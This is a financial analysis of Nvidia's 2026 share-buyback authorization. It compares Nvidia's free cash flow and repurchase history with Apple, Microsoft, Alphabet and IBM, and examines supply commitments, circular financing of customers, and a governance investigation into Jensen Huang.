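| Apple, fiscal 2022 | $111.4 billion | 28% | $126 billion |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2024 | $74.1 billion | 30% | $79 billion |
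| Alphabet, 2025 | $73.3 billion | 18% | $76 billion |
| Nvidia, year to July 2026 | $126.9 billion | 42% | $127 billion |
| Nvidia, year to October 2026 | $148.6 billion | 41% | $149 billion |

When Nvidia's board voted, the company was generating about as much cash, adjusted for inflation, as Apple had four years earlier. Apple's cash flow was also growing. In the quarter to December 2025, it produced nearly $54 billion of operating cash flow, about $24 billion more than a year before. If its next three quarters only matched the previous year's, its free cash flow for fiscal 2026 would have been around $123 billion. Nvidia's lead over Apple was small in September and became clear only with the October results.

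Outside technology, Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, reported free cash flow of $148.5 billion for 2022, when oil prices were very high. Nvidia has just equaled that in nominal dollars but is about $18 billion behind after adjusting for inflation.

Nvidia stands out more for how little revenue it needed. With $303 billion of revenue, it matched the cash Apple generated from $394 billion in fiscal 2022. Microsoft is the only company in the table that kept a larger share of its revenue as cash, at 46% in fiscal 2003 compared with Nvidia's 42%. Microsoft was selling Windows and Office, which cost almost nothing to copy, and it had very little capital expenditure. Nvidia sells hardware that weighs more than a ton as a full rack and contains parts from dozens of suppliers. Its cash margin is unusual for such a product, but it is not the highest of any technology leader. Nvidia's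 revenue was more than nine times Microsoft's in fiscal 2003.

Nvidia's free cash flow also grew faster, from $27 billion to $127 billion in two and a half years. Apple's grew fastest after the iPhone took off, rising from $9 billion in fiscal 2009 to about $43 billion in fiscal 2012, and then took ten more years to reach its 2022 level. In Microsoft's best recent year, free cash flow was 25% higher than the year before, and in Alphabet's it was less than 1% higher.

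Intel and Cisco were at their heights in 2000, when each was briefly among the most valuable companies in the world. Neither generated nearly as much free cash flow that year as Nvidia does now, even in constant dollars. Intel spent more than half of its operating cash flow on factories. Cisco resembles Nvidia more, since it sold the equipment for a rapid buildout and left most of the manufacturing to others, but its free cash flow was 27% of revenue, compared with 42% for Nvidia. Both Intel and Cisco had larger free cash flows later, when investors were much less excited about them. Cisco's reached $19 billion in fiscal 2023, almost four times what it was in 2000, and Intel's reached about $21 billion in 2020.

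The comparison with IBM is rougher because American companies began publishing cash flow statements in their present form only in the late 1980s, after IBM's best years in mainframe computers. IBM's net income in 1984 was $6.6 billion, or about $21 billion in September 2026 dollars, on revenue of $46 billion. Its free cash flow was probably lower, because it built its own factories and owned many of the machines its customers rented. Nvidia's net income in the October quarter alone was three times IBM's inflation-adjusted net income for all of 1984.

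### The authorizations divided by free cash flow

A company with more cash can authorize a larger buyback without being bolder. Dividing each authorization by the company's free cash flow over the previous four reported quarters shows how many years of free cash flow, at that rate, the full buyback would use.

| Announcement | Increase | Free cash flow, preceding year | Increase divided by free cash flow |
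|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, July 2004 | $30 billion | $13.5 billion | 2.2 |
| Microsoft, September 2008 | $40 billion | $18.4 billion | 2.2 |
| Apple, April 2013 | $50 billion | about $45 billion | 1.1 |
| Apple, May 2018 | $100 billion | $54.3 billion | 1.8 |
| Chevron, January 2023 | $75 billion | $37.6 billion | 2.0 |
| Apple, May 2024 | $110 billion | $101.9 billion | 1.1 |
| Microsoft, September 2024 | $60 billion | $74.1 billion | 0.8 |
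| Alphabet, April 2025 | $70 billion | $74.9 billion | 0.9 |
| Nvidia, May 2026 | $80 billion | $119.0 billion | 0.7 |
| Nvidia, September 2026 | $150 billion | $126.9 billion | 1.2 |

Nvidia's record $150 billion buyback increase is large in dollars but ordinary relative to its free cash flow. It equaled 1.2 years of free cash flow, close to Apple's records of 2013 and 2024 and well below Apple's 2018 record. Nvidia would have had to authorize about $234 billion to match the 2018 ratio. By October, Nvidia's four-quarter free cash flow had grown enough that $150 billion equaled almost exactly one year of it.

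The older ratios of 2 or more come from multiyear plans, so they overstate how fast those companies meant to spend. Apple's 2018 figure is high because the company was drawing on cash it held abroad.

It also makes sense to combine the May and September increases, because Nvidia's board approved them only four months apart. Together they total $230 billion, or 1.8 years of free cash flow, the same ratio as Apple's 2018 increase. Nvidia's total remaining authorization was then $235 billion, or 1.9 years of free cash flow, compared with about $110 billion, or 2.0 years, for Apple after its 2018 vote. Relative to free cash flow, Nvidia's board was about as ambitious as Apple's had been, but Nvidia held far less cash.

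The demanding part of the buyback plan is its schedule. Nvidia expects to spend $235 billion on buybacks by the end of January 2028, almost exactly the $234 billion of free cash flow it would generate in sixteen months at the October quarter's rate. Dividends at the present rate would take about $32 billion. To cover both, Nvidia's total free cash flow over the period must be about 14% higher than at the October quarter's rate. Otherwise, it has to borrow, sell investments or buy fewer shares. A 14% increase is modest while revenue is doubling every year, but it would be hard to achieve in a downturn. Free cash flow also excludes purchases of stakes in other companies, on which Nvidia spent $42.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027.

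### Who supplies the cash

Apple's cash comes from a very large number of people. It has more than two billion devices in use, and its annual reports for fiscal 2023 to 2025 list no customer accounting for more than 10% of sales. Shoppers or phone carriers pay for an iPhone soon after it leaves Apple, and Apple pays its suppliers later. In September 2024, Apple owed suppliers $69 billion and its customers owed it $33 billion. Nvidia was in the opposite position in July 2026, with $63 billion due from customers and $15 billion due to suppliers. This difference in timing is one reason Apple's free cash flow was 112% of its net income in fiscal 2022, while Nvidia's is now 62%.

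Microsoft is often paid before it delivers its services, because companies sign multi-year contracts for software and cloud services and pay for many of them annually in advance. As of June 2025, customers had paid Microsoft nearly $65 billion for services it was to deliver over the following year. Customers can decline to renew, but few can stop using Office or Windows quickly, so Microsoft's cash receipts fall slowly when business is bad.

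Nvidia depends on a much smaller group of customers. It divides its data center customers into hyperscale, meaning the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and a second category of AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. In the October quarter, hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion and the others $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing. Hyperscale customers therefore provided just over half of Nvidia's total revenue, while 7% came from markets outside data centers, such as gaming PCs and cars.

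| Quarter | Hyperscale | Other data center customers | Hyperscale share of data center revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| To July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 59% |
| To April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
| To July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| To October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

Sales outside hyperscale grew 195% in the year to October, while all data center revenue grew 110%. This implies that hyperscale sales grew about 71%, so their share of data center revenue fell. But the table understates how much Nvidia depends on the largest companies, by an amount it does not disclose, because some of the AI clouds in the other category rent computing power to them. If Microsoft rents Nvidia processors from a smaller cloud company, for example, Nvidia's sale to that company counts as other, although Microsoft's spending pays for it. Nvidia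 listed hyperscalers' use of AI clouds among the reasons for the other category's growth in July.

The money owed to Nvidia is also concentrated among a few customers. On 26 October 2025, four direct customers owed 22%, 17%, 14% and 12% of the money due to Nvidia, according to Game Industry Library (2025). Together they owed 65% of the $33.4 billion total, or about $22 billion. Direct customers are the companies Nvidia bills, including manufacturers that build servers for others, so these four are not necessarily the companies that use the chips. A late payment by any of them could change a quarter's cash flow by billions of dollars.

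Large buyers have advantages. A company like Alphabet is far less likely to default than a startup, and it orders in quantities that let Nvidia plan production years ahead. The weakness is that these buyers are all spending on the same thing at the same time. Alphabet's operating cash flow rose by $39 billion in 2025, to $165 billion, but its capital expenditure also rose by $39 billion, to $91 billion, so its free cash flow hardly changed. Part of that spending went to Nvidia, though Alphabet also designs its own AI chips and pays for buildings. Some of the cash Nvidia now plans to give its shareholders would otherwise have gone to its customers' shareholders.

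That arrangement lasts only while the customers think the processors will earn back their cost. Nvidia's cash flow would collapse if a handful of boards changed their minds, whereas Apple's would collapse only if hundreds of millions of people did. Nvidia's smaller buyers are even less secure. In its July commentary, the company described many AI clouds and model makers as "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support," and it has begun helping some of them obtain the data centers they need.

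## Repurchase records: how much of an authorization is spent

Some companies never finish the buybacks they announce. The largest technology companies mostly do, but at very different speeds. The table shows how much four of them spent on buybacks each year, in billions of dollars, with the amounts their boards approved that year in parentheses.

| Fiscal year | Apple | Microsoft | Alphabet | Nvidia |
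|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 89.4 (90) | 32.7 (60) | 59.3 (70) | 10.0 (8) |
| 2023 | 77.6 (90) | 22.2 (0) | 61.5 (70) | 9.5 (25) |
| 2024 | 94.9 (110) | 17.3 (0) | 62.2 (70) | 33.7 (50) |
| 2025 | 90.7 (100) | 18.4 (60) | 45 (70) | 40.1 (60) |
| Total | 353 (390) | 91 (120) | 228 (280) | 93 (143) |

Nvidia's spending figures come from Equibles, a website that compiles data from company filings, and most of the others come from annual reports. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so each one appears in the row for the previous year, with fiscal 2026 in the row for 2025. Microsoft's figures include shares it withheld to cover employees' taxes.

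Apple treats its authorization much like an annual budget. From the start of its program to September 2025, it spent $816 billion of the $915 billion its board had approved, or 89%. The unspent $99 billion was about one year's purchases, and the board had approved $100 billion only five months earlier. Apple spent the most in fiscal 2024, when it bought back $94.9 billion of its shares.

Microsoft also spends what its board approves, but slowly. It finished the four programs it announced between 2013 and 2021, which totaled $180 billion. The last, for $60 billion, took from November 2021 to March 2025. By June 2025 it had used less than $3 billion of the $60 billion approved in September 2024. Its buybacks fell by almost half between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, while its capital expenditure rose from $24 billion to $65 billion. Alphabet spent close to what its board authorized until 2025,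 when it cut its buybacks before the pause in 2026.

Nvidia has dropped a plan of this kind before, when its managers had a better use for the money. In November 2018 it said it would return $3 billion to shareholders by the end of fiscal 2020. Four months later it agreed to buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, for $6.9 billion, and Equibles lists no buybacks for fiscal 2020, 2021 or 2022. Shareholders had little reason to complain, because Mellanox's products became the basis of Nvidia's very large networking business.

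### What Apple got for $816 billion

Apple's shares outstanding, adjusted for later stock splits, fell 44% from 26.3 billion in September 2012 to 14.8 billion in September 2025, even after counting all the stock it issued to employees. Someone who held the same shares throughout ended up with a 78% larger stake in the company. Between fiscal 2012 and fiscal 2025, Apple's net income rose 2.7-fold and its earnings per share rose 4.7-fold.

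Most of that reduction came early, when the shares were cheaper. In fiscal 2013 to 2016, Apple spent $133 billion and its share count fell by 5.0 billion. In fiscal 2021 to 2024, it spent $348 billion and the count fell by only 1.9 billion. Because the share price had risen, each share of net reduction cost about seven times as much. Apple's later authorizations were much larger in dollars but did less to increase the remaining shareholders' ownership stakes.

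### Nvidia's buybacks in fiscal 2027

Nvidia spent about $22 billion on buybacks in the October quarter. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in total, including a dividend of 25 cents a share scheduled for 1 October. The dividend cost about $6.0 billion, which leaves about $22.1 billion for buybacks. The change in the remaining authorization gives a similar figure of $21.7 billion. Nvidia had $99.0 billion left in July, the board added $150 billion in September, and $227.3 billion remained on 25 October. The exact figure will be in the 10-Q, which is late.

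| Fiscal 2027 quarter | Buybacks | Dividends | Total | Total as a share of free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 26 April | $19.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $19.6 billion | 40% |
| To 26 July | $19.7 billion | $6.0 billion | $25.8 billion | 121% |
| To 25 October | about $22 billion | about $6 billion | $28.1 billion | 64% |
| Nine months | about $61 billion | about $12 billion | $73.4 billion | 65% |

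In the July quarter, Nvidia returned more than its free cash flow to shareholders. It also raised $24.9 billion that quarter by issuing debt, which lifted its long-term debt from $7.5 billion in January to $32.4 billion. Nvidia had other expenses, including stakes in other companies, so we can't say that the debt paid for the buybacks. But Nvidia could not have paid for everything it did that quarter without borrowing or selling investments.

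Nvidia has not yet broken Apple's record of $94.9 billion in share repurchases in one year. Its highest total for a full financial year is $40.1 billion, in fiscal 2026, less than half of Apple's record. It spent about $65 billion over the latest four quarters, or two-thirds of the record. To pass Apple in fiscal 2027, Nvidia would have to spend about $34 billion in the quarter that ends in January, about 50% more than it spent in the October quarter.

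Nvidia's buybacks were very low in one of the latest four quarters. The company bought back $12.5 billion of shares in the quarter to October 2025, according to company commentary published by Boardroom Alpha, a corporate governance data firm. Subtracting that and the $23.8 billion of the first half from the total for fiscal 2026 leaves $3.8 billion for the quarter to January 2026. In that quarter Nvidia also bought $5 billion of Intel stock and began paying for the technology of Groq, a chip startup. Its buybacks rose to $19.3 billion in the next quarter. Because the amounts vary this much, a single quarter is a poor guide to whether Nvidia will finish its program.

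### The pace the plan needs

Nvidia still planned in November to use its remaining authorization through fiscal 2028, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of its filings. Five quarters remained after 25 October:

$227.3 billion ÷ 5 = $45.5 billion a quarter

To spend the remaining $227 billion by 30 January 2028, Nvidia would have to buy back about $45 billion of shares a quarter, roughly double what it bought in the October quarter. That is $182 billion a year, nearly twice Apple's annual record. If Nvidia kept buying $22 billion a quarter, it would spend $110 billion by that date and have $117 billion left.

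Nvidia bought back shares somewhat faster after the September vote. It spent about $14 billion in the nine weeks before the announcement ($1.6 billion a week) and about $7.7 billion in the four weeks after it ($1.9 billion a week). To finish on time, it would have to spend $3.4 billion a week for 66 weeks.

Nvidia may well intend to start slowly and speed up as its revenue grows. It could begin with $30 billion in the January quarter and add about $8 billion each quarter, but it would then have to spend $61 billion in the last quarter. That would nearly match or exceed its total buybacks in the first nine months of fiscal 2027. The heaviest buying would also fall in the quarters that are hardest to forecast.

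### The cash the plan presupposes

In June 2026, Jensen Huang said Nvidia would return at least 50% of its free cash flow to shareholders, up from about 43% in fiscal 2026. Huang resigned as chief executive in November and Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, but the buyback schedule has stayed the same.

Dividends at the present rate would cost about $30 billion over the five quarters, which brings the planned capital return to $257 billion. If Nvidia met its pledge by returning exactly half of its free cash flow, it would have to generate $514 billion over the same period.

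| Share of free cash flow returned | Free cash flow needed over five quarters | Per quarter | Multiple of the October quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $515 billion | $103 billion | 2.3 |
| 65% | $396 billion | $79 billion | 1.8 |
| 75% | $343 billion | $69 billion | 1.6 |
| 100% | $257 billion | $51 billion | 1.2 |

Nvidia's free cash flow was only $43.8 billion in the October quarter, but growth could close the gap. In August, Nvidia forecast that revenue would rise 70% in fiscal 2028. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reported that Kress raised the forecast to 75% on the November earnings call, although investors had wondered whether she would scrap it after Huang's departure. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, including the $130 billion it expects in the January quarter. Growth of 75% would bring revenue to $741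 billion in fiscal 2028, or $871 billion over the five quarters including January's.

In the first nine months of fiscal 2027, Nvidia turned 38.7% of its revenue into free cash flow. At that rate, revenue of $871 billion would produce about $337 billion in free cash flow, and the planned capital return would take 76% of it. At the fiscal 2026 rate of 45%, the return would take 66%. The November increase in the forecast has little effect on the 76% figure, which would be 78% under the earlier forecast of 70% growth.

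So the schedule fits Huang's pledge only because he said "or more." If Nvidia returned just 50% of that $337 billion, it would have about $139 billion for buybacks after dividends, leaving $88 billion of its authorization unspent. To pay for the full $227.3 billion out of half its free cash flow, it would have to turn 59% of revenue into free cash flow for five quarters in a row. It has reached that rate in only one quarter this year, the quarter that ended in April.

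Nvidia would need much less growth if it paid out all its free cash flow. At the 38.7% rate, revenue growth of about 26% in fiscal 2028 would cover its buybacks and dividends. Revenue would then average about $134 billion a quarter, barely above what Nvidia expects for the January quarter. The company could therefore complete the plan even if sales fell far short of expectations, provided it spent almost nothing on anything else. But it already has other payments to make, including taxes on employees' stock awards, which took $2.4 billion in the July quarter and are not deducted from free cash flow.

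The 38.7% rate could also be too low or too high. Slower sales growth would tie up less cash in inventory and unpaid customer bills, so a larger share of revenue should turn into cash. But slower growth might also come with lower prices or customers who pay late. Cisco's 2001 inventory write-off is a reason not to count on slower growth freeing up cash.

### How far Nvidia's share count has fallen

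Nvidia spent $122 billion on buybacks between January 2023 and July 2026, and its share count fell by 2.1%, from 24.66 billion (adjusted for its 2024 stock split) to 24.15 billion. Apple spent $133 billion in its first four years of buybacks, and its share count fell by 19%.

The main reason is price. Apple was worth roughly $400 billion to $750 billion for most of those four years, while Nvidia passed $1 trillion in 2023 and $5 trillion in 2025. Stock issued to employees accounts for much of the rest.

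Spending the remaining $227.3 billion would reduce Nvidia's share count more visibly. At $200 a share, it would buy 1.14 billion shares. If Nvidia keeps issuing stock to employees at the recent rate, about 115 million new shares would offset part of this, and the share count would fall by about 4.2% over the five quarters. The fall would be 5.8% at $150 a share and 3.3% at $250. Apple's share count fell by an average of 4.3% a year from 2012 to 2025. At $200 a share, Nvidia's would fall a little more slowly than that, even with Nvidia spending at nearly twice Apple's record rate.

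An authorization is a sum of dollars, so the drop in Nvidia's share price since October means it can buy more shares. Nvidia will lose part of that benefit if it sets its employees' stock awards in dollars, because each award will then have to contain more shares.

### IBM, which bought heavily as its sales fell

IBM spent $70 billion on buybacks from 2010 to 2014 and reduced its share count by 24%, from 1,305 million to 991 million. Its revenue peaked at $106.9 billion in 2011, then fell to $92.8 billion by 2014 and $77.1 billion by 2019.

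The buybacks were part of a plan that IBM's chief executive, Sam Palmisano, announced in May 2010. He promised operating earnings of at least $20 a share by 2015, and the company expected a lower share count to provide a good part of the increase. The plan seemed to work for a while. Between 2011 and 2013, revenue fell 7% and net income rose only 4%, but earnings per share rose 14%. Palmisano's successor, Ginni Rometty, gave up the $20 target in October 2014 after another weak quarter. IBM spent about $18 billion on buybacks and dividends in each of 2013 and 2014, more than its free cash flow, which by the company's own measure was $15.0 billion in 2013 and $12.4 billion in 2014.

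Critics such as the economist William Lazonick have long argued that buybacks take money from the investments that keep a company competitive. IBM seems at first to fit this argument. It spent $30 billion on research and development in those five years, less than half what it spent on its own shares, and it was late to cloud computing, which Amazon had been selling since 2006. The earnings target may have done as much harm as the money spent on buybacks, because it gave managers a reason to cut costs every year up to 2015 and to avoid projects that would lose money at first.

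The opposite explanation is that IBM bought back shares because its business was already running out of good places to invest. Companies were replacing their own hardware and its service contracts with rented computing, and it is not at all clear that another $70 billion would have let IBM beat Amazon in a business so different from its own. IBM did try to enter the market by buying the cloud company SoftLayer for about $2 billion in 2013. Some of the fall in revenue was also deliberate or outside IBM's control. The company sold its low-margin server business to Lenovo in 2014, and a strong dollar reduced the value of its foreign sales.

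IBM cut its buybacks to less than $5 billion a year from 2015, and its revenue kept falling, which counts somewhat against the critics. The earlier buybacks might already have done the damage, but they were probably more a symptom of IBM's trouble than its main cause. They did make the trouble harder to see in earnings per share.

Nvidia spent 2.9 times as much on buybacks as on research and development in the first half of fiscal 2027 ($39.0 billion against $13.4 billion), a higher ratio than the 2.3 that makes IBM look bad. But Nvidia's research spending in the July quarter was 64% higher than a year earlier, while IBM's was flat for years and then fell. Nvidia's revenue was also doubling. Its ratio is high because it has far more cash than its engineers can use, and would be worrying only if research spending stalled while buybacks continued.

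IBM is a better example of the risk in cheap shares. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, spent $10.9 billion on IBM stock in 2011, and he wrote to his shareholders the next year that he hoped the price would languish. He expected IBM to spend $50 billion on buybacks over five years, which would retire 250 million shares at an average price of $200 but only 167 million at $300. The price did languish, and IBM retired many shares, but Buffett began selling in 2017, saying that IBM had run into tougher competitors than he had expected.

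## Regulatory filings: other claims on Nvidia's cash and doubts about its accounts

In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent more on shares in other companies ($42.4 billion) than on buying back its own ($39.0 billion), according to the cash flow statement in its 10-Q for the July quarter. It had spent $1.2 billion on shares in other companies in the same months a year earlier.

| Six months to 26 July 2026 | Cash in | Cash out |
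|---|---|---|
| Operations | $74.4 billion | |
| New debt | $24.9 billion | |
| Sales of shares in other companies | $7.2 billion | |
| Debt securities sold or repaid, minus purchases | $4.8 billion | |
| Share purchases by employees | $0.5 billion | |
| Purchases of shares in other companies | | $42.4 billion |
| Buybacks | | $39.0 billion |
| Dividends | | $6.3 billion |
| Employees' taxes on stock awards | | $4.5 billion |
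| Capital expenditure | | $4.5 billion |
| Groq license and acquisitions | | $3.2 billion |
| Added to the cash balance | | $11.8 billion |

Without the new debt, the cash balance would have fallen by about $13 billion.

The table leaves out research spending because operating cash flow already deducts it. Research cost $7.1 billion in the July quarter, or 7% of revenue. Acquisitions have been small too. Most of the $3.2 billion went to Groq for a license, on which Nvidia still owed about $1 billion in July. In November, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share open AI models, according to secwatch.observer.

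### Promises to suppliers

Nvidia's supply commitments, which are promises to buy components, manufacturing and capacity, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. They more than tripled in six months, while quarterly revenue rose 42%. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* reports that Kress attributed the July increase mainly to memory. Nvidia also announced deals with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of a server.

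The July 10-Q has the latest full schedule, in billions of dollars:

| Commitments on 26 July 2026 | Rest of fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | 92 | 87 | 100 | 279 |
| Cloud services for Nvidia's own research | 3 | 8 | 18 | 29 |
| Data center leases not yet begun | 0 | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Equity investments | 18 | 3 | 4 | 25 |
| Capital expenditure | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
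| Agreements to rent from AI clouds | 0 | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Leases Nvidia expects to pass to others | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 106 | 196 | 422 |

*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in October.

Most of this is the cost of products Nvidia expects to sell, which free cash flow already takes into account, so subtracting all of it from the cash available for buybacks would be a mistake. Nvidia's cost of revenue was $29.1 billion in the October quarter. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of costs. But if revenue reaches the $741 billion implied by Kress's forecast for fiscal 2028, with a gross margin of about 71.5%, that year's costs will be about $211 billion, and $390 billion would cover 22 months.

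The commitments are reasonable if the forecast is right, but if sales stop growing, Nvidia will be paying for parts faster than it can use them. It may already be doing so to some extent. In July, Nvidia had $92 billion of supply commitments due in the second half of fiscal 2027, but its cost of revenue for those two quarters should be only about $66 billion. The other $26 billion or so would have to go into inventory and prepayments, unless Nvidia pays later or changes its orders. Some of the agreements let it cancel or reschedule before it places a firm order, possibly at a cost.

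In July, Nvidia had set aside $2.1 billion for purchases it no longer expected to need, less than 1% of its supply commitments. If it did not need 10% of its October supply commitments, it would lose $39 billion, nearly as much as its free cash flow in the October quarter.

Free cash flow leaves out one large item, equity investments. Nvidia had committed to $21 billion of them through January 2028, but it bought twice that much in six months. On the assumptions used earlier, the planned buybacks and dividends would leave about $80 billion of free cash flow over the five quarters to January 2028. Equity purchases at the first-half pace would use $106 billion over the same period. Nvidia would have to slow either the buybacks or the equity purchases, sell some of its stakes, or borrow more.

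Nvidia may find it hard to sell its stakes in other companies quickly. In July it held stakes worth about $99 billion, but more than half were in private companies, and $36.9 billion of the public ones were under temporary sale restrictions.

### How circular financing works

Many of the companies Nvidia invests in also buy its chips, which critics call circular financing. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends all of it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and spends about $2.5 billion making the chips, so its free cash flow rises by $7.5 billion, ignoring tax. But free cash flow excludes the $10 billion investment. Nvidia ends up with $2.5 billion less cash than it started with and a stake that cost $10 billion.

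The sale is real, since the developer has the processors, and the stake may be worth far more than Nvidia paid. But the arrangement looks like ordinary demand in both revenue and free cash flow. If the developer fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and a customer.

A guarantee can have the same effect without Nvidia paying anything at first. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to back part of the rent and power bills for a data center site that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. A landlord might hesitate to build on that scale for a young company without a strong credit rating, but the project can go ahead because Nvidia has promised to pay if OpenAI defaults. The site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* reported that the guarantee covers construction, power and transmission costs.

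Nvidia's liability is capped at $105 billion. It starts in fiscal 2029 as the first of nine phases opens, shrinks over each phase's 20-year lease and ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Spread evenly over 20 years, the maximum would be about $5 billion a year, less than Nvidia now pays in dividends each quarter. But a default could bring the payments forward, and would probably come when other AI developers were also in trouble. Kress said that each generation of equipment at the site could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue.

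Nvidia also has $36 billion of agreements with AI cloud companies, which buy its equipment and rent the capacity back to it for a certain period. If other customers will pay more, the cloud company can take the capacity back and rent it to them, which reduces what Nvidia owes. Nvidia sometimes gets a share of that revenue. But if nobody else wants the capacity, Nvidia has to pay to rent chips it has already sold.

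### How much revenue depends on it

Nvidia's equity purchases in the first half of fiscal 2027 equaled 24% of its $177.8 billion revenue. At most, then, 24% of revenue in those months could have been this money returning directly as chip sales. The true share is certainly lower, because Nvidia also buys stakes in companies that are not customers, and AI developers spend money on salaries and other expenses.

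The share of revenue that depends on Nvidia's support could still be higher than 24%, because a developer with $10 billion from Nvidia can often borrow more against it or attract other investors who see the investment as a sign of confidence. Nvidia's filings don't give enough information to estimate that effect. The Ohio guarantee, by contrast, can't have contributed to chip sales at that site yet.

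Nvidia's surplus is smaller after subtracting its investments. Free cash flow in the first half was $69.9 billion. Subtracting the $42.4 billion of equity purchases and adding back the $7.2 billion from sales of stakes leaves $34.7 billion, less than the $45.3 billion Nvidia returned to shareholders over the same months. This measure understates the surplus if the stakes keep their value, because Nvidia could eventually sell them. It is the better measure if Nvidia has to keep investing in its customers to keep its sales growing.

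Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, made the critics' case in August. Nvidia's sales to hyperscale customers had grown 13% in a quarter, while sales to all other customers had grown 25%. He argued that Nvidia supported those other buyers by letting customers pay later and by building up $581 billion of commitments, guarantees, leases and equity stakes. Peddie, an analyst who follows graphics chips, said Nvidia was turning from a technology company into a finance company.

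The $581 billion total exaggerates the problem because it combines components Nvidia needs for its products, guarantees that cost nothing unless a tenant defaults, and shares Nvidia has already paid for. The argument about late payment is also weaker than it looks. According to the 10-Q, Nvidia gives longer payment terms, from 90 days to a year, on purchases by customers with investment-grade credit ratings. Five direct customers owed 70% of the money due to Nvidia in July. That is a lot of credit for a few companies, but it doesn't show that Nvidia is lending to weak startups so that they can buy chips.

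Kress answered the critics on the August earnings call. She said the returns on the investments would be excellent and "our risk is limited" (Fortune, 2026). She expected AI labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year and argued that other customers could use the same equipment if one lab cut its plans.

Her second argument holds if one lab fails while the others keep growing, but if demand fell generally, Nvidia would have few places to send the equipment. On the $741 billion forecast, a quarter of the business would be about $185 billion in fiscal 2028, from companies that depend heavily on outside investors. Some of those purchases will reach Nvidia through large cloud companies, which would bear part of the loss.

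Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, is the usual cautionary example from the internet boom. By 2000 it had promised about $8 billion of financing to its customers, roughly a quarter of a year's sales. Many of them were new phone companies that soon went bankrupt, and Lucent lost both the loans and the orders. Nvidia could absorb such a loss much more easily, since it generates a great deal of cash and Lucent was short of it. But Nvidia's financing, measured by its recent equity purchases, was about as large relative to sales as Lucent's.

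### How the largest buyers pay

The biggest cloud and internet companies pay for chips mainly with cash from their own businesses, such as advertising, software and online shopping. Alphabet, for example, does not need Nvidia's money to buy Nvidia's chips, so circular financing can't explain most of Nvidia's revenue.

But their spending has begun to outgrow that cash. On the August call, transcribed in Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, Nvidia's management said the top five hyperscalers' capital expenditure was expected to be nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If the five are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, their combined operating cash flow in 2025 was about $600 billion. It would have to more than double in two years to cover the 2027 figure, even if they paid nothing to shareholders.

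A company can cover the difference by stopping share buybacks, as Alphabet had done when Hoffman contrasted it with Nvidia in 2026. Early that year, Alphabet forecast that its capital expenditure would rise from $91 billion to between $175 billion and $185 billion. It had spent $45 billion on buybacks in 2025, so stopping them would pay for about half of the increase. Companies can also borrow. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and it financed a data center in Louisiana through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl.

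Some evidence supports the view that Nvidia's surplus is just its customers' capital expenditure. Nvidia's hyperscale sales for fiscal 2027 should be around $220 billion, a little over a quarter of what the top five hyperscalers plan to spend in calendar 2026. At Nvidia's gross margin, about 20 cents of each dollar they spend becomes Nvidia's gross profit.

Taken literally, though, the view is true of any company that sells to other businesses. Intel's surplus in the 1990s came from PC makers, which passed the cost on to computer buyers within months. Nvidia's customers have to recover the cost of its processors over several years, from services that are still growing. Nvidia's surplus is as real as Apple's, but it arrives before anyone knows whether the final customers will pay enough to justify the spending on processors. This matters because the buyback depends on sixteen months of future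 cash.

On the same call, management said the cloud industry's backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet used, exceeded $2 trillion. This is evidence of demand, but AI labs account for much of the backlog, and their ability to pay depends on investors.

### Huang's resignation and return

On 8 November 2026, Nvidia's independent directors opened an investigation into Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that had bought Nvidia chips. They hired outside lawyers to find out whether the relationship broke US law or company policy. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and Kress led the company on an interim basis when it reported its October quarter five days later. The board had reinstated Huang by 3 December, when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, according to MarketWatch's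 *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026).

Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia misses 10-Q deadline after finding ‘material weaknesses’ in controls* that the investigation has expanded to include Huang's relationships with Nvidia employees, possible breaches of export controls, and a relationship between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former sales chief, and a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer. The directors have not announced any finding that anyone broke the law.

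The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 November that the SEC was conducting a civil inquiry into Nvidia, including whether its disclosures misled investors. Three days later, Reuters reported that enforcement staff were examining possible accounting issues. Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia’s accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008*, noted that neither Reuters nor The New York Times, which confirmed the inquiry, could identify the issues. One of the Times's sources said the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges. The SEC declined to comment to Reuters.

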